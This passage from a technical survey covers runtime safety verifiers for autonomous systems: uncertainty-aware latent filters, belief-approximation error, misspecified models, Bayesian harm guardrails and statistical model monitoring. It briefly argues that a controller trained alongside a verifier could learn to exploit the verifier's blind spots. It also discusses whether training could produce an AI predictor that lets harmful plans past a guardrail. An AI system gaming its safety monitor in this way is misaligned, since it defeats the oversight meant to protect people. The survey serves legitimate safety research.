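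### Optimism in unfamiliar situations

The M&M's failures reflect a general weakness. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates it with a simulated car whose training data never include a drive into a forbidden area. When the world model predicts such a drive, the imagined car suddenly jumps to a safe place. The value function learns from these predictions, so it treats the drive as safe. The predicted images look normal, so checking whether the predicted latent state is familiar would not catch the mistake.

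Seo and colleagues therefore check whether the combination of latent state and action is familiar. They train several extra networks to predict the next latent state, each as a Gaussian distribution, and measure how much the networks disagree:

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the outcome is random but well understood, and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, u is large, which indicates a lack of training data.

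The filter counts any transition with u above a limit as a failure, so the value function learns to avoid unfamiliar situations in advance, just as it avoids known failures. Conformal prediction sets the limit. For each recorded run, the program finds a value of u that only a small fraction of the run's transitions exceed, then applies the ranking step to these values. It must work with whole runs because successive steps in a run depend on each other and are not exchangeable.

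This calibration limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations, but it does not indicate how many unfamiliar ones the filter detects, because the calibration data contain none. In a version of the car task with no failures in the training data, the calibrated filter recognised 95 percent of the unsafe states. This fell to 43 percent when the researchers raised the limit by 0.3.

They also tested the filter in a simulation where an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives the results over 1,000 starting positions. The last row is for a version that measures the total spread of the predictions, and so does not separate randomness from lack of data.

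| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Total spread of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The new filter prevented a third of the failures that the original one allowed, but it intervened five times as often. Treating all randomness as dangerous reduced failures only slightly further and left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The new filter also failed less often than the original on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, when the researchers replayed 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed.

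A failure rate of 20 percent is still high. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can also be wrong in familiar situations, and that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system.

### Information that the camera does not provide

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when sensors lack information that safety depends on. They distinguished an estimation gap, where the latent state does not show whether a failure is happening now, from a prediction gap, where it shows a failure once it has happened but does not let the model predict it.

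One experiment created an estimation gap by having a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it used a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

Accuracy figures partly hide this problem. A simple classifier was 87 percent accurate at judging whether the wax was too hot from colour images alone, compared with 97 percent from infrared images. The researchers therefore estimated the mutual information between the images and the safety label, which measures how much the images reduce uncertainty about the label. The colour images removed about 22 percent of the uncertainty and the infrared images about 80 percent.

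They then trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the timing was still poor because the colour images contained little information about temperature. The researchers measured temperature by the brightness of the wax in the infrared image, with failure at 0.75. The filter with both cameras intervened at an average of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.07, while the new filter intervened at an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

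In the experiment on the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can detect spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

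The researchers used these 50 spills to calibrate each filter's threshold so that it would wrongly admit about 12 percent of the movements that cause a spill. The threshold was a predicted probability of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, each filter allowed a spill 14 percent of the time. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter blocked 82 percent of attempts and the filter with touch blocked 40 percent.

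The camera-only filter is extra cautious because it lacks information, not because its threshold is bad. If the images before a pour do not depend on whether the bottle is full, any filter that uses only those images must block pours from full and empty bottles equally often. The camera-only filter came close to this, blocking 86 percent of pours from full bottles and 82 percent from empty ones. A filter using an exact belief based on the same images would also block both equally often, although the belief would correctly give a probability of 0.5 that the bottle was full. Calibration made the learned filter cautious enough, but making it less cautious without causing more spills would require another sensor.

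### When the world model is confidently wrong

Disagreement between networks reveals a lack of training data, but networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery area in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low even in the slippery area. Both the original latent filter and the filter of Seo and colleagues let the car hit an obstacle.

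Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, the filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image, and it uses recent errors to choose a radius q. It then finds the lowest value of V among all latent states within distance q of the next prediction, and admits the proposed action only if that value exceeds the threshold. When predictions are accurate, q shrinks and the filter behaves much like the original. In the slippery area the errors grew, so the filter intervened earlier and steered the car clear of the obstacle.

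The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that adjusts itself during operation. Suppose the target is that 10 percent of errors exceed the radius. The filter starts with the 90th percentile of past errors and updates its working error rate α_t after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(0.1 − m_t),

where m_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, one such miss lowers α_t from 0.1 to 0.055, so the filter moves to the 94.5th percentile. Each step without a miss raises α_t by 0.005. Nine good steps therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10 percent whatever the source of the errors.

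This holds only over long periods. With these settings, the miss rate after T steps can differ from the target by up to 0.95/(0.05T), which is 0.19 after 100 steps. At ten steps per second, the bound allows a miss rate of up to 29 percent over the first ten seconds. To limit this, the filter starts with its largest permitted radius and reduces it as data accumulate.

Cao and Bansal limit the radius to keep the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real, and they set this limit by ordinary conformal prediction on earlier runs. Their coverage theorem for the complete method therefore assumes that the new run resembles the earlier ones. A slippery area that was absent from the calibration data breaks this assumption, and the true error could then exceed the largest radius at every step. The theorem also covers prediction errors, not failures, and the values inside the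 radius still come from the faulty world model.

Cao and Bansal report that their filter also reduced failures in a simulated manipulation task and on a real robot. Its main advantage over a measure of disagreement is that it responds to what happened, but it can only detect errors that appear in the latent state. A camera-only model of the wax task might predict every image correctly while the wax overheats, and the filter would then not enlarge its radius.

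## Does approximation error fade or change the verdict?

Most of the fast methods above replace the exact belief with an approximation, and each step's error carries over into the next belief. Boyen and Koller argue that this does little damage, because random transitions keep erasing old errors and new readings do not enlarge them on average. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* counters that a small error in the belief can have severe consequences for decisions, while a large one can be harmless. In its example of a harmless error, a machine stamps two parts, and a fault in the machine probably spoils both. A belief that treats the parts as independent is therefore badly wrong, but this does not matter if the factory decides about each part separately. The danger for a verifier is a tiny error in the probability of the few rare states from which the proposed action is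 unsafe.

### From belief error to exit-probability error

Let b be the exact belief, b̂ the approximation and r(s) the probability that the proposed action leaves the recoverable set from state s. The error in the exit probability is

Σ_s (b(s) − b̂(s)) · r(s).

Since r(s) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when r is 1 in every state where b̂ is too low and 0 in all the others. It then equals the total shortfall in those states, which is the total variation distance d between the two beliefs. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the same limit for overestimates, so the exit probability is wrong by at most d.

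The error in the exit probability is smaller if the action is about equally risky in every state. In the icy-road example, r is 0.2 on ice and 0.001 on a good road, so an error of d in the probability of ice changes the exit probability by only 0.199d. A verifier that has no information about which states the error affects has to allow for the full d. Even if its estimate is zero, it can then certify an exit probability below 0.001 only if d is below 0.001.

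Boyen and Koller measure error by relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), here D = KL(b‖b̂) with natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance d is at most √(D/2), so a relative entropy below 0.000002 ensures that d is below 0.001. A larger relative entropy can also leave d below 0.001, because d can be much smaller than this bound.

### Factored beliefs and contraction

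Boyen and Koller's 1998 method divides the state variables into groups, keeps the full joint distribution within each group, and treats the groups as independent. For the drone with 30 parts, six groups of five need 6 × 32 = 192 probabilities instead of about a billion. At each step the program predicts and weights as the Bayes filter does, using the network's structure to avoid listing every state. It then computes each group's distribution and discards the correlations between groups. In the earlier warning-light example, the method would overestimate the probability of a double failure if the two parts were in different groups.

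Their argument that such errors fade starts from two beliefs that disagree completely. Suppose one is certain that the road is good and the other that it is icy. After one step, the first gives probabilities of 0.95 for good and 0.05 for ice, and the second gives 0.1 and 0.9. They now agree on at least 0.1 for good and 0.05 for ice, a total of 0.15. The mixing rate γ is this overlap for the pair of present states where it is smallest:

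γ = min over s₁, s₂ of Σ_{s′} min{T(s′ | s₁), T(s′ | s₂)}.

Boyen and Koller prove that each prediction multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs by at most 1 − γ. The idea is that the transition can be split into two cases. With probability γ, the next state does not depend on which belief was right, so the difference disappears. Otherwise, the difference can remain. A particular reading may increase the relative entropy, but readings do not increase it on average. If the approximation adds at most ε at every step, the expected error is therefore at most

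ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … ≤ ε/γ.

On the road this is ε/0.15, or about 6.7 times the error added per step. To keep the expected relative entropy below 0.000002, each step may add at most 0.0000003.

Errors can fade much faster than this. Suppose the verifier starts with a 0.5 probability of ice when the correct value is 0.05. Three predictions would reduce the error from 0.45 to 0.28 without readings, but to 0.007 if the alarm stays silent after each one. Boyen and Koller also found that readings made the error vary more but usually lowered its average.

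A different problem is that large systems can have very small mixing rates. If 30 independent parts each change condition with probability 0.01 per step, each part has a mixing rate of 0.02, but the whole system has a mixing rate of at most about 10⁻²¹, because two states that differ in every part almost never lead to the same next state. Boyen and Koller avoid this by using the mixing rates of separate groups of parts. If the approximate belief treats the groups as independent, the whole system contracts at a rate of at least (γ/r)^q, where γ is now the smallest group rate, r is the largest number of groups that any group depends on, and q is the largest number that any group influences.

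They tested the method on a network for monitoring motorway traffic, with ten variables in the belief. The readings came from a simulation of the same network, so the model was correct. The table compares three ways of grouping the variables, averaged over eight runs. The fourth column gives the largest average total variation distance that Pinsker's inequality allows.

| Group sizes | Speed-up over exact filter | Average relative entropy | Average distance at most | Calculated mixing rate |
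|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 15 times | 0.0006 | 0.017 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3, 2, 4, 1 | 20 times | 0.015 | 0.087 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3, 3, 4 | 20 times | 0.13 | 0.255 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If the reported values are in bits, as one formula in the paper suggests, the distances are 17 percent lower.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee here. Even if each step added a relative entropy of only 0.000001, the bound for two groups of five would be 25, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the relative entropy reaches 2. Yet the measured error stayed small and did not grow over a run of 1,000 steps, so errors faded much faster in practice than the theorem guarantees.

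The measured accuracy is still far from what a threshold of 0.001 requires. The best average in the table is 300 times the sufficient value of 0.000002. In the 1,000-step run, the relative entropy reached 0.065 at its worst, which allows a distance of up to 0.18. Boyen and Koller also measured the error for two single variables, the car's sideways and forward manoeuvres. The distance for the sideways manoeuvre averaged about 0.00007 and reached about 0.01, while the distance for the forward manoeuvre averaged about 0.001 and reached about 0.035. A verifier whose exit probability depended on only one of these variables would be accurate enough at most steps, but perhaps not at the worst ones.

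### Permanent faults

Suppose a motor is either sound or defective from the start and never changes. A sound motor and a defective one have no next state in common, so the mixing rate γ is zero. The bound ε/γ then divides by zero and places no limit on the error. One such fault makes the mixing rate of the whole machine zero, however quickly everything else changes.

A fault that can begin during operation but never goes away is only slightly better. If it begins with probability 0.0001 per step, the mixing rate is 0.0001 and the bound is 10,000 times the error added per step. The contraction argument is therefore weakest for permanent and rare faults, which are among the conditions a verifier most needs to track, and any correction has to come from the readings.

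### When a filter recovers from a wrong belief

Research on filter stability examines whether an exact filter that starts from a wrong belief eventually agrees with one that starts from the right belief. An approximation error at one step affects later steps in the same way as a wrong starting belief. A filter can recover because the transitions erase the influence of earlier states or because the readings reveal the true state.

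McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, combine the mixing rate γ with the corresponding overlap ω between the readings that different states produce. They prove that the expected distance shrinks exponentially if

(1 − γ)(2 − ω) < 1.

The second factor is there because a reading can push two beliefs apart. In one of their examples, a single reading raises the average total variation distance from 0.15 to 0.186. (The paper's own figures are twice as large because it uses a different scale.)

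On the icy road, ω is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the product is 0.85 × 1.7 = 1.445 and the condition fails. The error still faded quickly in the example with silent readings. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its proof does not account for how informative readings can correct a belief. The condition always holds if γ is above 0.5, but the road would have to change far more often to reach that value. In a system with actions, the same test uses the smallest mixing rate over all actions. If the system passes, the result holds for every controller, which is useful when a verifier cannot rely on the controller's behaviour.

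Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, rely on the readings alone. They require any two beliefs to predict readings that differ by at least a fraction g of the difference between the beliefs. For a system with S states, the summed difference between the exact and the approximate belief after t steps is then, on average, at most

(1 − g⁴)^t · S.

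This holds for any transitions, so it covers a permanent fault that the sensors reveal. Golowich and colleagues call the formula an informal statement. If it holds as written, the expected distance for the slip alarm, which has g = 0.7, is below 0.001 after 26 steps. For a permanent fault that raises the alarm's probability only from 0.1 to 0.2, g is 0.1, and the formula gives about 69,000 steps to reach the same distance, or nearly two hours at ten steps per second. The theorem also assumes that the approximate belief starts with the same probability for every state, and that there are at least as many possible readings as states, a condition the drone with a billion states would not meet.

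More general conditions guarantee that the error fades in the long run. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) proves this for finite models in which different beliefs always predict different readings in the long run. The error also fades if every reading is possible in every state and the transitions erase any differences that the readings cannot reveal. A model with a permanent fault that affects no reading meets neither condition.

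Mehta also presents a known example in which the error never fades. A system moves around a ring of four states, staying where it is or advancing by one with equal probability, and a sensor reports without error whether the state's number is odd or even. The verifier can track every move but cannot determine which of two opposite states the system is in. If the correct probabilities of those two states are 0.9 and 0.1 and the verifier starts with 0.5 and 0.5, the distance stays at 0.4 forever, even though the system visits every state. A sensor with occasional errors would make the initial error fade, because the verifier could no longer track every move with certainty.

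These theorems concern a single error, but an approximate filter makes a new one at every step, which requires stronger conditions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a filter whose model is slightly wrong at every step, which adds a term to McDonald and Yüksel's condition. In its four-state example, the extra term raises the value from 0.49 to 0.88, much closer to the limit of 1.

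Less is known about continuous states. According to *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026), under the weaker condition, in which the readings need not reveal everything, researchers have proved stability only for finite and linear Gaussian models. *A PDE approach to quantitative asymptotic stability of the optimal filter* (2026) describes a partial result for linear systems whose initial belief is not Gaussian. In the long run, the two filters agree on the averages of smooth, bounded functions of the state. This result may not cover exit probabilities, which can jump at the edge of the recoverable set.

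### Small average errors that reverse verdicts

The rates and bounds above apply to averages over possible readings. An average distance of 0.001 would allow the belief to be completely wrong at one step in 1,000, or once every 100 seconds at ten steps per second. Boyen and Koller warn that the error can be large after a very unlikely sequence of readings, although it then shrinks again if the system mixes. A sudden hazard may produce such a sequence.

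When the exit probability is close to the threshold, a small error can change the verdict. If the threshold is 0.05 and the true exit probability is 0.051, an estimate of 0.049 makes the verifier admit an action that it should block. Such mistakes may happen often, but each adds little expected loss. With the losses used earlier, 1 for blocking and 20 for leaving the recoverable set, admitting this action has an expected loss of 1.02, compared with 1 for blocking it. Under these losses, an error of d in the exit probability raises the expected loss by at most 20d.

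A missing hypothesis is more dangerous. Pruning, the loss of particles and the loss of a mode can all set the probability of a real possibility to zero. The earlier motor has a permanent defect with probability 0.001. If the approximate belief leaves out the defect but is otherwise exact, its distance from the correct belief always equals the correct probability of the defect given the readings. Evidence does not change this probability when averaged over all possible readings, so the average error stays at 0.001 and looks negligible for as long as the motor runs, even though the error approaches 1 in the one motor in 1,000 that has the defect.

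None of the results above rules this out. Boyen and Koller's bound does not apply when the approximate belief gives zero probability to a possible state, because the relative entropy is then infinite. McDonald and Yüksel, and also Mehta, assume that the wrong belief gives some probability to every state that is possible under the correct one.

### Selection of underestimated actions

Errors can also do more damage if the learned controller tends to propose actions whose risk the verifier underestimates. The published evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning with a limit on some cost, such as the number of collisions. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains the mechanism. If a network's cost estimates are right on average but contain random errors, training that favours the action with the lowest estimate tends to favour actions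 whose estimates are too low. The estimated cost of the chosen action is then too low on average.

Wu and colleagues checked this by running the controller for 100 episodes at various points in training and comparing the actual costs with the estimates. A standard method severely underestimated the costs and often exceeded the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also calls underestimated cost a key cause of violations during training. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) attribute violations to both biased estimates and exploration that ignores cost.

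These studies concern costs that a network learns to estimate, not exit probabilities computed from a tracked belief. The claim that the same thing happens with a runtime verifier rests on argument rather than a published finding. Suppose the controller may try ten actions, each with a true exit probability of 0.06, and the threshold is 0.05. If the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, any one action passes with probability 0.16, but at least one of the ten passes with probability 0.82.

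In practice the errors would not be independent, because all ten estimates use the same belief. If that belief gives ice too little probability, the verifier underestimates the risk of every action that is dangerous on ice, and the controller gains less by trying more actions. Training could still exploit the error over many runs. A controller that is rewarded for speed and trains with the verifier switched on gets more reward by holding speed where the verifier misses the ice, so training would make such proposals more common. An average error measured with an earlier controller would then understate the verifier's error with this one. The argument is much weaker for a controller that finished training without the verifier and proposes only one action at a time.

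### Ways to allow for the error

The simplest precaution is to add the error bound d to the estimated risk and admit an action only if the sum is at most the threshold. If d is valid for the current belief, every admitted action meets the threshold, however the controller chose it. But the verifier also blocks more actions. After an alarm followed by silence, holding speed on the icy road had an exit probability of 0.030, so the verifier would still admit it at a threshold of 0.05 if d were 0.017. If d were 0.087, the table's bound for four groups, the verifier would block every action, even one with an estimated risk of zero.

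A valid d is also hard to obtain. Most theorems bound just the average error, and an average of 0.001 guarantees only that the error exceeds 0.01 at most a tenth of the time. Boyen and Koller got their figures by comparison with an exact filter, which isn't possible when the exact filter is too slow to run.

Designers can reduce the errors that affect verdicts by choosing the approximation according to its effect on decisions. In the warning-light example, they would put the two parts whose joint failure is dangerous in the same group and ignore stronger correlations that do not affect any verdict. *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) reports that the choice of groups can greatly affect the quality of decisions. Finding good groups with the earlier value-directed method can take time proportional to the square of the time needed to solve the POMDP, but designers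 can do this before deployment.

A verifier can also become more cautious when its estimates are uncertain. Wu and colleagues train several networks to estimate the cost and use the mean plus k standard deviations. A verifier could do the same with several independent particle filters. If five filters give exit probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, the mean is 0.034 and the standard deviation is 0.010. With k = 2 the total is 0.054, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.05 blocks an action that it would admit based on the mean alone.

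In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this correction reduced violations but also ruled out some good policies. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same drawback for a similar correction. For a verifier, running five filters also takes five times as much computation as running one. If all five have lost the particles that represent a fault, their estimates agree and the correction adds nothing.

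The remaining option is to get better information. After the first alarm on the icy road, the probability of ice was 0.449. Suppose the car brakes briefly to test the grip, and the wheels slip with probability 0.95 on ice and 0.05 on a good road. The probability of ice becomes 0.94 if they slip and 0.04 if they do not. Both values are far enough from 0.246, where the verdict changes, that a moderate error in the belief would not change the verdict. If the verifier blocks an action and the fallback controller brakes, the car gets this information without a separate test.

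Otherwise, each test takes time and must itself be safe. Choosing the best tests is a POMDP planning problem. Golowich and colleagues show that informative readings make near-optimal planning easier, but their algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. They also point out that designers can often improve the sensors but usually cannot change how the system moves. A better sensor would help without any planning, but it would require extra hardware.

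## Can the verifier trust its model?

Even an exact Bayes filter gives the correct belief only if its model is correct. Some models have the right states but the wrong probabilities. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.7 to a slip alarm sounding on ice when the true probability is 0.8. More data reduce these errors, and interval models can allow for them in the meantime. Other models lack a relevant variable, such as whether the alarm works. Intervals around the existing probabilities may not cover such an omission, as Skurka and colleagues found with their coarse models.

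### A failed alarm

Suppose the wire to the slip alarm has broken, so the alarm never sounds. The verifier's model has no state for a broken alarm, so the verifier treats each silent reading as evidence of a good road. Its estimated probability of ice falls until it settles near 0.015, and it admits the action every time. But the readings contain no information about the road, so the verifier should give the same verdicts as it would with no readings and block the action from the eighth step on.

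The filter can correct itself if the designer adds the missing variable. Suppose the alarm is broken from the start with probability 0.001. A broken alarm is always silent, while a working one stays silent with probability about 0.86 per step, because it sometimes gives false alarms and the road sometimes ices over. Each silent reading therefore multiplies the odds of a broken alarm by about 1.17. After 45 silent readings, a broken alarm is more likely than a working one. After 51, or about five seconds at ten steps per second, the verifier blocks the action, which it would never do without the extra variable.

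### When every candidate model is wrong

A verifier can also keep several candidate models and use the readings to weigh them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that when none of the models is true, the posterior still tends to concentrate near the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proves a similar result for observations that depend on one another, as successive sensor readings do. His conditions involve both the prior and the process that generates the data, so a designer cannot ensure convergence by choosing the prior alone.

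The closest model in this sense is the one that gives the observations the highest average log-probability, which is not necessarily the one that best predicts danger. Suppose that in each second a camera sees a lane marking with probability 0.5 and, independently, the wheels slip with probability 0.01. Model A is correct except that it gives slipping a probability of 0.001, and model B is correct except that it gives the marking a probability of 0.7. The divergence per second is 0.014 for A and 0.087 for B. After 100 seconds the average difference in log-probability is 7.3, which corresponds to odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of A, even though its probability of slipping is ten times too low.

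*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the best-fitting parameters may not be meaningful or desirable, particularly when the data contain outliers.

The posterior can also concentrate on one model when neither is better than the other. Suppose one model assigns an alarm probability 0.2, another assigns it 0.8, and the true probability is 0.5, so both are equally wrong. Each reading multiplies or divides the odds between them by 4, so the log-odds follow a random walk. After 100 readings, the numbers of alarms and silences typically differ by about 10, which gives odds of about a million to one for one of the two models.

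*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a similar example, in which the posterior eventually recovers when one wrong model is better than the other. But it also cites a classification problem with infinitely many parameters in which most of the posterior stays on bad models forever, although the particular bad model keeps changing. According to *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, the posterior does approach the closest model under fairly broad conditions, so such failures are possible but not inevitable.

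### A posterior over whole models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit harm when nobody knows which model is true. It starts with a set of theories, each giving probabilities for all sequences of observations and the probability that each proposed action will cause harm. For a runtime verifier, a theory is a whole model and harm means leaving the recoverable set.

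They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote on the risk of an action, the correct member may be outvoted. If the committee instead uses the highest risk that any member predicts, it never underestimates the true risk. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the guardrail ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm under any remaining theory is above the limit.

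The guarantee depends on how far the true theory's weight can fall through misleading evidence. Let w be this weight and P its initial value, the prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show that the expected value of 1/w never increases. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its initial value. The probability that w ever falls below δP is therefore at most δ. If α is below δP, the guardrail keeps the true theory throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, and its highest risk estimate is then never below the true risk. For a given α, this probability is at least

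1 − α/P.

For example, with 1,024 equally weighted theories, P is 1/1,024. Setting α to 0.00005 gives a guarantee of 1 − 0.0512, or about 0.95. At α = 0.0001 the guarantee is about 0.90, and at α = 0.001 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. With a million equally weighted theories, a guarantee of 0.95 needs an α of 0.00000005. A designer who adds theories to make sure the true one is included must therefore also take less plausible theories seriously.

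Suppose there are two theories in the road example: the alarm works (prior weight 0.999) or it is broken (0.001). With α at 0.00004, the guardrail keeps the broken-alarm theory until an alarm sounds. It blocks the action at the eighth silent reading, whereas the verifier that averaged over both possibilities blocked it only at the 51st. However, a working alarm is silent for the first eight readings in about 28 percent of runs, and the guardrail blocks the action in those runs too.

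### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated bandit with ten actions, each described by ten features with values 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s marked which features counted, and an action's average reward was the number of marked features whose value was 1. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at first. The actual reward varied around this average with variance one. If it exceeded a threshold, the bandit "exploded" and the episode ended. Since high rewards caused the explosions, the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each guardrail and limit.

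A guardrail given the true list allowed almost no explosions when the limit on harm probability was small. At a limit of 0.1 it allowed many, because 25 actions that each carry a risk of 0.1 lead to an explosion with probability 0.93. A guardrail that averaged the risk over the posterior allowed no explosions at small limits and many at larger ones.

The new guardrail's results depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, though sometimes with both more explosions and less reward. For large α, its estimates were at or above the true risk far more often than the formula guarantees. But when an action's true risk was 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated it, so the high overall rate came from less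 dangerous actions.

The experiment favoured the guardrail because the true theory was one of the 1,024 and had the same prior weight as the others. The results therefore show how much caution reduces performance when the set of theories includes the true one, but they don't test what happens when it is missing. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds require a non-zero prior weight for the truth, and show with an example of two equally wrong models that the posterior may otherwise never settle.

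### The disinterested predictor

A realistic set of theories is too large for exact calculation, so a trained network would have to estimate the posterior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training could produce a network whose errors combine to let a harmful plan through. Their network estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. They call it disinterested because its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it.

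Under their theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most C × R. To define R, they group randomly initialised networks by how well the networks meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, because harm on the scale they consider requires many coordinated errors and training does not directly encourage those errors. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

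Even with the theorem, the verifier needs a good model. The paper assumes that the set of candidate models contains a correct one, on the grounds that language and computer code can express every known scientific model. It also measures safety relative to the posterior instead of the truth, and leaves open whether there is enough data for the posterior to reflect a hazard. In the road example, a network could reproduce the averaged posterior perfectly and still allow the action for the first 50 silent readings. The paper also assumes that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the risk of the whole deployment acceptable.

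### Testing the model during operation

The practical alternative is to check whether the machine still behaves as the model predicts. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof covers a real machine only as far as the model is adequate. It describes ModelPlex, which derives runtime checks from a proved model and compares the machine's observed behaviour with what the model allows. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends such checks to systems with hidden states. In the road model, however, every sequence of alarms and silences is possible, so a check has to consider how probable the readings are.

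The usual check for a Kalman filter is the normalised innovation squared. For a single sensor, this is the squared prediction error divided by its predicted variance. In the earlier example, the filter predicted a distance of 40 metres with a total variance of 16. A reading of 44 metres gives a value of 1, and a reading of 70 metres gives about 56. If the model is right, the value exceeds 6.63 with probability 0.01.

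The designer chooses this false-alarm rate, as *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains, but the rate applies to each individual test. At ten readings per second, a rate of 0.01 means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) therefore marks a robot as suspect only after several bad readings in a row, and as faulty only if they continue. If the errors are independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once a day. The method also flags a robot whose progress has stalled, even if its readings pass the innovation test.

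Many filters discard readings that are too far from the prediction, which can make the test misleading. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual reference values no longer apply to the readings that remain. For example, a filter with one sensor might discard readings whose test value is above 3.84, which 5 percent should exceed if the model is right. The remaining values would then average 0.76 instead of 1 under a correct model. If the true variance is twice the predicted one, they average 0.985, so the overconfident filter looks almost perfectly calibrated.

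*On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) adds that a statistically optimal test of the filter does not necessarily detect the most faults or detect them soonest.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

Testing each reading separately would not reveal the broken slip alarm, because silence is always the more probable reading and only the long series of silences is improbable. The Bayes filter already computes the probability of each reading when it normalises the belief, so a monitor can multiply these probabilities over time. But a monitor that keeps testing will eventually get an improbable result by chance.

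In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test a model by placing imaginary bets against it. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each reading, it assigns a payoff to every possible outcome so that the expected payoff under the model is at most 1. After the reading, it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the actual outcome. By Ville's inequality, if the model is right, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 0.01.

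The monitor could detect the broken slip alarm by betting all its wealth on silence at every reading, which would multiply that wealth by about 1/0.86 = 1.17 each time the alarm stayed silent. Its wealth would reach 100 after 30 silent readings, or three seconds. But a single alarm would reduce it to zero, so the monitor could never detect a wire that breaks later. Kurečka and colleagues average the wealth of many strategies instead of relying on one.

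Their method also works with interval models, where a bet must be fair for every probability in the interval. In one of their examples, a model puts the probability that a robot's move succeeds between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind from the left raises the actual probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, the average is 0.75, the middle of the interval. A monitor that counted only successes would therefore miss the wind, but it could detect the wind if it also recorded the direction of each move.

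In tests on 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments, the new monitors generally detected wrong models sooner than previous monitors. They missed far fewer wrong models when given more informative features of the history. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the designer still has to choose features that reveal the errors that matter.

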